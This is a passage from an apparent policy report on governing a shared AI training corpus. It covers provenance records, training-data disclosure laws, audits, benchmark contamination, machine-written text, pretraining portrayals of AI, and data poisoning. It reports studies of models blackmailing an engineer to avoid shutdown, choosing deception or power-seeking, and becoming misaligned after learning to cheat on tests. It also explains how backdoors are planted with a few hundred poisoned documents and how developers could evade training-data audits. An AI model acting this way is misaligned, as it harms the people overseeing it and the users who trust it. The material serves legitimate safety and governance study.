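A company in the commons could promise to train only on filtered text and then add other data, and nobody outside the company would know. Similarly, a writer who withdraws an essay from the corpus can't find out which models have already been trained on it. Checking either requires a record of each document, which curators can keep fairly easily, and a way to link those records to a finished model, which is much harder.

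### One document's record

Suppose a hydrologist posts an essay about river floods on her website and the commons collects it. The record for the essay might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address; collected by the commons' own crawler | Finding the owner and other pages from the site |
| Date | 14 March 2026, with the site's rules for crawlers on that day | Showing whether the owner had objected by then |
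| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution, from the foot of the page; text only, not the photographs | Letting members check the terms and the evidence for them |
| Fingerprint | Two 64-character codes, one for the page as collected and one for the cleaned text | Identifying the exact text without showing it |
| Filters | Passed the quality rules; flagged by the hazard word search for a passage on cholera; cleared by the classifier | Re-checking the decision when a filter changes |
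| Corpus version | In versions 3 and 4 | Linking the essay to the models trained on those versions |
| Removal request | Received from the author on 2 September 2026; left out from version 5 | Proving that the curators acted, and when |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a code that a program computes from the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly write another text with the same code. After deleting the essay, the curators would keep its code and address so that the next crawl didn't bring it back. To catch copies on other sites, they would need the looser comparison they already use to remove near-copies.

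### What audits of existing datasets found

The licence is the entry most likely to be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for post-training, back to their sources. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70 per cent of them, and the group found error rates above 50 per cent, often because a site listed more permissive terms than the dataset's author had intended. By the end of 2024 the group had audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content across all the datasets came from sources that barred commercial use.

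Baack and colleagues explain that whoever compiles a dataset may own rights in the arrangement and can license those, but this doesn't change the terms of the documents inside. Many people believe that Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, is openly licensed because the collection has an open licence, but its documents don't have one. Similarly, a program can easily find a Creative Commons notice on a web page, but it can't determine whether the notice covers the article or only a borrowed photograph.

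Some text that is free to use is also wrongly treated as copyrighted. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but the specific books have yet to be identified. If a commons paid for that research once, every member would gain usable text.

Consent can also change after collection. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 websites that had supplied three well-known corpora, including C4, which Google built from a 2019 crawl. Within about a year, site owners had changed their crawler rules to bar AI developers from more than 5 per cent of all tokens in C4 and more than 28 per cent of tokens from its most actively maintained and important sites. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4. A copy of C4 downloaded earlier does not reflect these changes.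 A commons that saved each site's rules on the day of collection, and checked them again before each new version, could at least distinguish text it collected despite an objection from text whose owner objected later.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU requires a public summary of training data for every general-purpose model sold or released there, covering all stages from pretraining through post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name large public datasets, describe their crawlers, and list the domains in the top 10 per cent by amount of text scraped. Developers can say much less about licensed data, and they give the total amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges.

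The form does not require developers to give the mix of sources, so a reader can't learn what share of a model's tokens came from a shared corpus, which is the best measure of a commons' influence. The hydrologist wouldn't learn much either, since a small personal site would rarely reach the top 10 per cent of domains. For other domains, the Commission only recommends that developers answer owners who ask. Its AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the data.

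The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect for new models in August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and most large developers took the whole year to publish theirs. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models without a meaningful summary. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four documents labelled as summaries, none from the best-known companies, and a similar document from Microsoft. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement started.

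Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on 242 points and converted the results into grades. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In response to the form's question about data from public sources, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

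*GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), tracks developers' summaries of their training data. At the latest count, AIAL had found 80 summaries and believed that 46 models still lacked one. OpenAI's summaries mostly get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's mostly C and D+, and Google's C+ and C. Pleias, which makes Common Corpus, gets A+ for both on its newest models. In August, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent now have them too.

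The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. AIAL counts optional answers as compulsory, so a developer can obey the law and still lose marks. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, scored 100 per cent on most sections partly because few questions applied to it. But some complaints don't depend on the scoring. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Google covered whole model families in one document despite differences in how it trained them.

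The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that regulators had asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules.

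California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it by suing under its general unfair competition law.

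The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents by the deadline. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems together and names only broad groups of sources, such as public data and data from partners. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that, a month before the deadline, OpenAI's copyright counsel told state lawmakers that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

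xAI is still fighting the law. An appeals court heard its case on 18 November 2026 but had not ruled by the end of the month. Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI points out that if California accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would cost it any secrets. The law is thus easiest to defend in court when developers reveal least.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, published in Tech Policy Press, Orr (2026) argues that more detail of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a list of contents doesn't explain why those contents are there. Nobody outside Anthropic, Google or OpenAI knows how their crawlers find new pages or which they visit first, and research on other crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Developers make many of these decisions by trial and error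 but later describe them as an orderly procedure, so readers never learn that there were alternatives and can't contest the choices.

He is right about the disclosures so far, though California does ask developers why they cleaned their data, and a stricter regulator could insist on a real answer. He also understates the value of plain lists. A publisher needs them to find out whether a developer took its articles, even if they give no reasons.

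His point is useful for designing a commons because a shared body has to argue about its rules before adopting them. It could publish each proposed change with the test results and the objections. For a decision like Meituan's to loosen its rule on alphabetic characters, it would also publish examples of the affected pages. A private developer could keep the same notes but has little reason to publish them. Some details of the commons' hazard filters would still have to stay private.

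### Matching a model to its declared corpus

Outsiders have to trust that a developer's summary of its training data is accurate. For stronger evidence, they can ask the developer to commit to its data before training starts. A program computes a short code, or fingerprint, for every document, then combines the codes in pairs, repeating until only one is left, which the developer publishes. If the developer later alters, adds or drops even one document, recomputing the final code will give a result that doesn't match the published one.

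This takes little computation. Olmo 3's final mix is roughly 24 terabytes at four bytes a token, and one ordinary processor core could fingerprint that much in about seven hours. To prove that the hydrologist's essay is among 9.7 billion documents, the developer supplies the 34 codes that lead from the essay to the published code, about a kilobyte of data. If it sorts the codes first, it can also prove that the essay is absent by showing the two neighbouring codes between which the essay's would fall. But these proofs work only for the exact text, and a developer could publish an accurate commitment to one dataset and train on another.

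An auditor needs a record of the training itself to connect the data to the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this record a training transcript. It contains the batches of data in order, the settings needed to repeat the run (including the random seed), and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Developers already save checkpoints in case a machine fails. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints would take up about 40 terabytes and cost less than $1,000 a month to store at ordinary prices.

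The developer publishes a fingerprint of each checkpoint during training, before it knows which parts an auditor will test. Otherwise, a dishonest developer might construct an innocent-looking path to the finished parameters. Earlier work on "proof of learning" aimed to show that somebody had done the training, but here the auditor needs the original transcript rather than a plausible substitute.

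An auditor can then test the transcript by taking one checkpoint, training on the next stretch of declared data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes re-running everything as the brute-force solution, which costs as much as the original training. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about $3.7 million, scaling up from the $75,000 estimate for a *Deep Ignorance* model. Re-running 5 of 100 stretches would cost about $190,000.

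Checking five stretches would probably expose large-scale cheating. A random check of five would include at least one falsified stretch 68 per cent of the time if the developer had falsified 20 of the 100, but only 5 per cent of the time if it had falsified one. The match is also never perfect, because chips running in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders. The auditor therefore has to allow some difference, and a small amount of extra text might change the result by less than that.

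*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes a test that needs less compute because it doesn't repeat any training. A model predicts a passage unusually well for a while after training on it, so an auditor can check whether a checkpoint has recently seen the batches that the transcript lists. This can catch a developer that claims to have used data it skipped, but undeclared text is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

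Outsiders who have only the finished model can look for memorised text. If a model completes a long, obscure passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that passage, and the test takes only a few queries. But most documents aren't memorised this way. Statistical tests of whether a large model was trained on a given document have often done barely better than guessing, since each document is typically used only once, among billions. Many of these tests also need the probability the model assigns to each word, which companies don't always reveal. Even when a model reproduces a text, the source may be unclear, since a famous speech could have come from any of many websites.

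A commons could plant unique strings of random characters in its corpus, each repeated many times, to improve the odds of detecting models trained on it. A model that predicts those strings must have trained on the commons' text, and using different strings in each member's copy would show whose copy had leaked. However, members could delete any strings they found.

Outsiders can at least search a fully open corpus directly. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds word-for-word matches in the training data within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but outsiders can't run this search at all on a model whose training data is private.

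### Showing that nothing else went in

The sole-supplier trust depends on proving that a developer used no other data, which is what the tests are weakest at. Chan and colleagues describe a developer that trains on its own scraped text first and then on the trust's data. Every part of the training on the trust's data would pass inspection. The auditor must therefore confirm that training began from random parameters, which the developer can generate from a seed both sides agree on in advance. The auditor must also confirm that the final checkpoint is the model on sale.

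Even then, a small addition to the training data is easy to hide. If a run the size of Olmo 3's were divided into 100 stretches, the 300 million tokens that restored some of the biology knowledge filtered out of the *Deep Ignorance* models would make up half of one per cent of a single stretch. A random check would usually miss that stretch, and might miss the extra text even if it covered the right one. To have a 95 per cent chance of re-running the one falsified stretch, a checker would have to re-run 95 of the 100.

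A developer could also hide its use of undeclared data by training a second model on it, having that model write millions of documents, and accurately declaring those documents as machine-written. The Commission foresaw something like this and asks for a general description of the data used to train such models, where known. To rule out this kind of evasion, an auditor would have to account for every large training run on the developer's chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* envisages this in its proposal for monitoring computing power. Post-training would also need a transcript, and it is hard to re-run when the model has been learning from live websites or human feedback.

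Developers would also have to let an outside auditor inspect their model's parameters, which are their most valuable asset. Chan and colleagues propose encrypting the checkpoints, but concede that an auditor must decrypt them to run the tests. A company might accept auditors who work on its premises and cannot take the parameters away. Even that would require much more trust than any leading developer has so far placed in an outside body.

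A members' archive needs to establish only how much of its members' training used the archive's text and whether they followed the rules for the rest, not that they used nothing else. Shared data is easier to check than private records. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, the developer sends the index numbers of the documents it used, and the trust, which already holds the text, can repeat the training without seeing anyone's private files. The trust could check the shared part of a member's data this way at modest cost, but it would have to rely on the member's declaration for the private part, backed by whatever penalties the rules provide.

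### Removing a document after training

When the hydrologist withdraws her essay, a commons can drop it from the next version, tell every member at once, and give her a list of the models trained on versions 3 and 4. Today she would have to write to each developer without knowing which ones had the essay.

Baack and colleagues point out that continually removing texts conflicts with keeping a dataset that anyone can verify hasn't changed. Fingerprints solve part of this problem, because a deleted essay's fingerprint can stay in the list, so the remaining texts can still be checked against the published total. But an auditor can't repeat a stretch of training if some of its text no longer exists. The commons could keep a sealed copy for auditors until they had finished checking the models trained on it. An author who wanted her text destroyed might reasonably object, and European law on personal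 data might support her.

None of this changes the models that have already trained on the essay. The only sure way to remove its influence is to train again without it, which would cost many millions of dollars for a leading model. Researchers have proposed dividing the data among several smaller models and combining their answers, so that only one model has to be retrained when a text is removed, but each model then sees too little text to be very good. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust a finished model to suppress particular knowledge, but it often comes back with further training, as O'Brien and colleagues found with safeguards added after pretraining.

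A commons can realistically promise only that a withdrawn document will be missing from the next model pretrained from scratch, which may not be trained for a long time. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on K3 instead of pretraining again, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the European rules, a company that modifies somebody else's model has to describe only the data it added. A commons could require developers to label every derived model with the corpus version used to train the original. It could also set a date after which members may not base new releases on an old version, but copies of an open-weight model would still circulate.

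An essay that appeared once in the corpus probably has little remaining influence. Models are far more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so the commons should give priority to personal details and to documents with many copies. In those cases the curators would have to search for every copy, since removing only the page the owner complained about might leave hundreds of others in the next version.

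## Keeping out test answers, machine-written text and harmful portrayals of AI

Some documents can spoil a model even though they contain no dangerous facts and their owners never objected to their use. Test answers inflate a model's scores, text written by other models may wear away rare knowledge, and stories about rogue AI may teach a model to act like one. Most of this material gets into a corpus by accident. (People also insert text maliciously, which calls for other defences.)

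### Test answers

Developers look for test answers by overlap matching, as the *MobileLLM-R2* team did. A program flags any document that shares a short run of words or tokens, usually 8 to 13, with a test question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open-source models, describes a version that gives rare runs more weight and requires a closer match for short questions. This version also records the file and line of every match.

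Very little text matches test material. The highest rate in any of the K2-Horizon datasets was 0.026 per cent of documents, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports removing 0.13 per cent of the 630 million rows in a web corpus. Some of the removed text only happens to resemble a test answer. *CIDR* (2026) reports removing 907 files from a collection of industrial source code, and 380 of them matched a single test task whose solution is a common way of splitting a list.

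This method misses almost all reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of a set of programming-contest problems. They then tried several developers' published matching methods on these passages, and no single method caught more than 6.5 per cent of them.

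Translation has the same effect. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a trillion-token corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that a text search can miss translated test questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a partial remedy for post-training data that compares passages by meaning as well as wording before a judging step decides what to remove. It removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the total. Comparing meanings across trillions of pretraining tokens would cost much more, so it is a good candidate for joint funding by members of a commons.

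The damage depends heavily on how often the answers appear in a model's training data, and when. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The gains vanished when the team changed the wording or the numbers in the problems, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

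Later in training, much less test data is enough to raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on three copies of six test sets, alongside ordinary examples, raised its average score from 42.5 to 53.3 per cent. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which four items per 10,000 were reworded test questions, the rate they estimated for real training data. Scores on a reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no reworded version in the data.

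*Olmo 3* therefore concentrated its matching on the last stages of pretraining, where earlier research had found the most memorisation. A commons cannot do the same, because it does not know which documents its members will use last. It also does not control post-training, where a few leaked questions seem to do the most harm.

Test answers do leak into pretrained models on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four Chinese open-weight models before any post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer, and neither had been in the input. Baidu's model reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error. The researchers then recalculated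 each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it remembers. It also misses anything the model remembers only roughly. Even so, a buyer who relied on the first column would have ranked these models wrongly.

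### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Cleaning the corpus cannot always keep a benchmark usable. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers widely used the benchmark to compare coding models until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and asked others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

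One was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious problems in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had left out. Even an excellent programmer would probably fail these tasks, so the highest honest score is roughly 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

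The other reason was that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, in up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Such recall helped more when the tests were faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled a project's release notes, which named the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the models' scores came from memory. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

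A commons could not have prevented this by removing every relevant document, because the fixes are part of the projects' own code, which programmers use every day and any coding model should learn from. It is more practical to retire such tests and write new ones.

### Markers, secret tests and a shared exclusion list

Test writers can put a marker string, a long random code, in every file of a new test so that developers can find those files and drop them. This fails if developers don't search for the marker, or if someone copies a question without it. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench, whose files carry such a marker, had got into the training data. A commons could run the search once for all its members.

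Secret tests are less likely to leak into training data, and OpenAI now favours questions that experts write privately. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes, and SWE-bench Verified had many even though three engineers had reviewed every task before publication. A commons could commission new questions, test members' models on them, and publish each set after retiring it so that outsiders can look for faults.

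Members could share one list of public test questions to remove from all training data. At present, each developer chooses its own list. The K2-Horizon team removed matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, while the Nemotron team checked 30. A third developer comparing its model with both on some other benchmark could not know whether either model's training data contained the answers. If members used one list and one matching method, differences in scores would be less likely to come from differences in cleaning. Small developers would also not have to collect the tests themselves.

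As with hazardous text, a list of what to remove also shows people what to study. CIDR's licensees receive a log that names each removed file and the test task it matched. The log is good documentation, but it could also guide anyone who wants to train on the answers. It reveals little about tests that are already public. For secret tests, the commons could distribute only fingerprints of short runs of words, so that developers could check their data without seeing the questions. Fingerprints cannot catch rewordings, so the curators would have to keep the full questions and check the data themselves for passages with the same meaning.

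Leaked safety tests matter more than leaked coding tests because a developer may rely on safety results when deciding to release a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, involving tests in which a model acting as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios resembling these tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Anthropic did this deliberately and disclosed it, but a corpus full of published safety tests might have the same effect without anyone noticing.

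### Machine-written text

A model trained on another model's writing can miss whatever the first model rarely mentions. Suppose one in 1,000 sentences of human text mentions an obscure fact, and a model trained on that text writes 1,000 new sentences. Even if the model has learned every frequency perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of its sentences mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it. Over many rounds of training models on earlier models' text, unusual facts and phrasings disappear first, and eventually the text becomes repetitive or makes no sense.

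Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace them, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random tenth of the original articles in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

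Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that same year that nobody deletes the human web each time a model adds to it. In their experiments, small language models got steadily worse if each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not if it was added to everything that came before. They also worked out the difference exactly for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the error of the first generation, which learns from real data alone, then the error of generation n is

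- with replacement: n × E
- with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if each generation's text replaces the earlier data, but only 1.55 times as large if the text is added to it. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original size. This result assumes that each generation adds the same amount of text and that the next one trains on all of it. If machines write faster than people, the human share shrinks more quickly. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues have shown, in similarly simple settings, that even a small fixed share of machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers also discard poor text, a step mostly missing from these experiments.

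Nobody knows how much of the web is machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated that AI-generated articles overtook human ones in November 2024, then levelled off at about half of new articles. Ahrefs, which sells search-engine tools, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74 per cent of them, but only 2.5 per cent were entirely AI-written. The figures differ mainly because Graphite classed each article as AI-generated or human, while Ahrefs looked for any AI-written text on a page. Both firms relied on detection software that makes mistakes, and neither measured how much of this text passes AI developers' quality filters.

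### An archive of text from before 2022

Several researchers have proposed preserving text from before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which physicists sometimes need because later steel contains traces of fallout. A group of lawyers and computer scientists that includes Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge has argued that this is partly about competition. Developers that collected their data early have a clean supply, while newcomers must collect from a web polluted with machine-written text, so the leaders' advantage could become permanent. Shumailov and colleagues made a similar point about early movers.

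The argument is weaker than it sounds for ordinary web pages, because Common Crawl still offers its pre-2022 crawls for free. Moonshot AI was founded in 2023 and has still built some of the strongest open-weight models. An early start probably matters more for material that was never in a public crawl, such as a company's own scrapes of sites that have since blocked crawlers. Old text also includes machine output, since much of the web in less widely spoken languages was machine-translated well before ChatGPT.

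The better reason for an archive is that nobody could now repeat the old crawls, and they may disappear if publishers succeed in having them deleted. A commons could keep mirrored copies of whatever it may lawfully hold, at little cost compared with new crawling. Models would still need newer text to cover later events, so the archive would mostly serve as a reference. Curators could use it to measure how often a detector mislabels human writing as machine-written. They could also train one small model on old text and another on the same amount of new text, then test both on rare facts that appear in both sets. If the model trained on new text did worse with every version of the corpus, machine-written text would be a likely cause.

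A ban on machine-written text would conflict with how developers now work. The MultiSynt corpus consists of machine translations, made because many languages have too little text of their own. NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how the viewpoints of invented people, based on census statistics, help to vary the training data for its Nemotron models. In such cases the developer knows which program wrote the text and from what source, and can check and limit it. A commons should record the same details for any synthetic text it supplies, so members can decide how much to use.

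### Portrayals of AI

A newly pretrained model that is told to act as an AI assistant must infer from its training text how AI assistants behave. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about how AI might deceive its makers. Some researchers fear that training on such text makes models more likely to behave as it describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea, using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens.

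They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds. For two more models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the training data. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations deceived people or seized power. In the other, the AIs considered doing so but chose to behave well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one, which served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge.

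| Training text | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples thus helped far more than removing bad ones. Post-training narrowed the difference, but with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. Adding good examples also lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four points. Surprisingly, after post-training the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because misbehaviour is easier to train out of a model that knows what it looks like. This is a reason not to assume that dark stories about AI do lasting harm.

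The 9 per cent figure has a problem similar to leaked test answers. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario in the first column, so the models had read a great deal about situations very like the test. The second column is better evidence because its scenarios had no documents of their own, but they were still short two-option questions about the same general kinds of misbehaviour.

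OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini and published the results in March 2026 as *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* OpenAI added the documents in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and post-training, and then trained the model heavily on mathematics and code. On the original two-option questions, good examples still helped and bad ones hurt, but both effects were smaller. In realistic chat tests, models given either kind of document usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a model given neither. When the models worked as agents, the documents made no significant difference on average.

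Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues wrote texts explaining Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories in which an AI acts admirably and the narrator describes its reasons. Together, these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training. That training was aimed at harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI had deliberately left safety training out, so the documents may work mainly by making later safety training more effective.

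Two studies from September 2026 found that the effect is fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping world in which an AI assigns crews either by a charter of fair rules or by lowest cost. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour low cost reduced that to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

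Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways, and the researchers hoped to prevent this with documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. Their models spoke more favourably of cheating but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. To find out whether its portrayals of AI were working, a commons would have to test how models behave as agents, because asking them about their values could be badly misleading.

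### Who should decide what the corpus says about AI

How much the pretraining corpus matters here depends partly on when in training the added documents appear. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last tenth of training or later, which any developer can do for itself. By contrast, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found advantages to starting earlier. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the documents. The models followed the values better, and chose better in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining rather than only at the end. Late insertion was enough to help the models resist users' attempts to trick them into harmful answers. If early insertion proves necessary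 in large models too, whoever controls the shared corpus will have a lasting influence on those models' character.

That influence can be hard to see. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models on different documents, then gave both the same fine-tuning, which taught them to prefer certain cheeses. One model's documents explained those preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by loyalty to American culture. After fine-tuning, the first model also favoured cheap art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Someone who inspected only the fine-tuning data would have found nothing to explain the difference.

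Most people would agree that an AI shouldn't blackmail anyone, but they disagree about many other behaviours. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using synthetic documents to make models more compassionate towards animals, which some members of a commons would welcome and others would regard as propaganda. OpenAI and Anthropic have published different accounts of how a model should behave. Removing text is also contentious. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and a similar filter in a shared corpus would discard much of what critics of AI companies have written.

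Because the evidence is mixed, the curators should leave human writing about AI in the corpus and label it by subject. They could separately offer sets of synthetic documents about good behaviour, identify each set's authors and the values it is meant to teach, and let members choose whether to add them and at what stage of training. Small developers without safety teams would probably benefit most. Members would have to disclose which sets they used, because otherwise outsiders could not tell why two models trained on the same corpus behave differently.

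An open corpus or a members' archive could work this way. A sole-supplier trust could also offer a choice of sets, but its developers would not be allowed to train on anything else, so the trustees would have to decide which values developers could choose from.

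## Guarding against poisoned data and errors that every model inherits

Anyone who can post on the web can leave text where a crawler will find it. Someone who does this to corrupt a model usually wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Standard tests don't reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A corpus shared by ten developers would be a more tempting target than any of their private ones, and an honest mistake in it would also reach all ten developers' models.

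### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training corpus grow. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make poisoning harder as models trained on more text. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016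 per cent of what a 13-billion-parameter model read.

A member of a commons therefore couldn't count on its private data to dilute the poisoned data. Even if only a tenth of its training text came from the shared corpus, that tenth could contain enough poisoned data to create a backdoor.

The team chose gibberish because it shows up right after pretraining, which makes the effect easy to measure. But this choice limits how far the result applies to serious harm. A model only has to stop making sense to write gibberish, whereas a harmful task requires it to do something coherent at the right moment, after post-training meant to prevent that. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also did not settle whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

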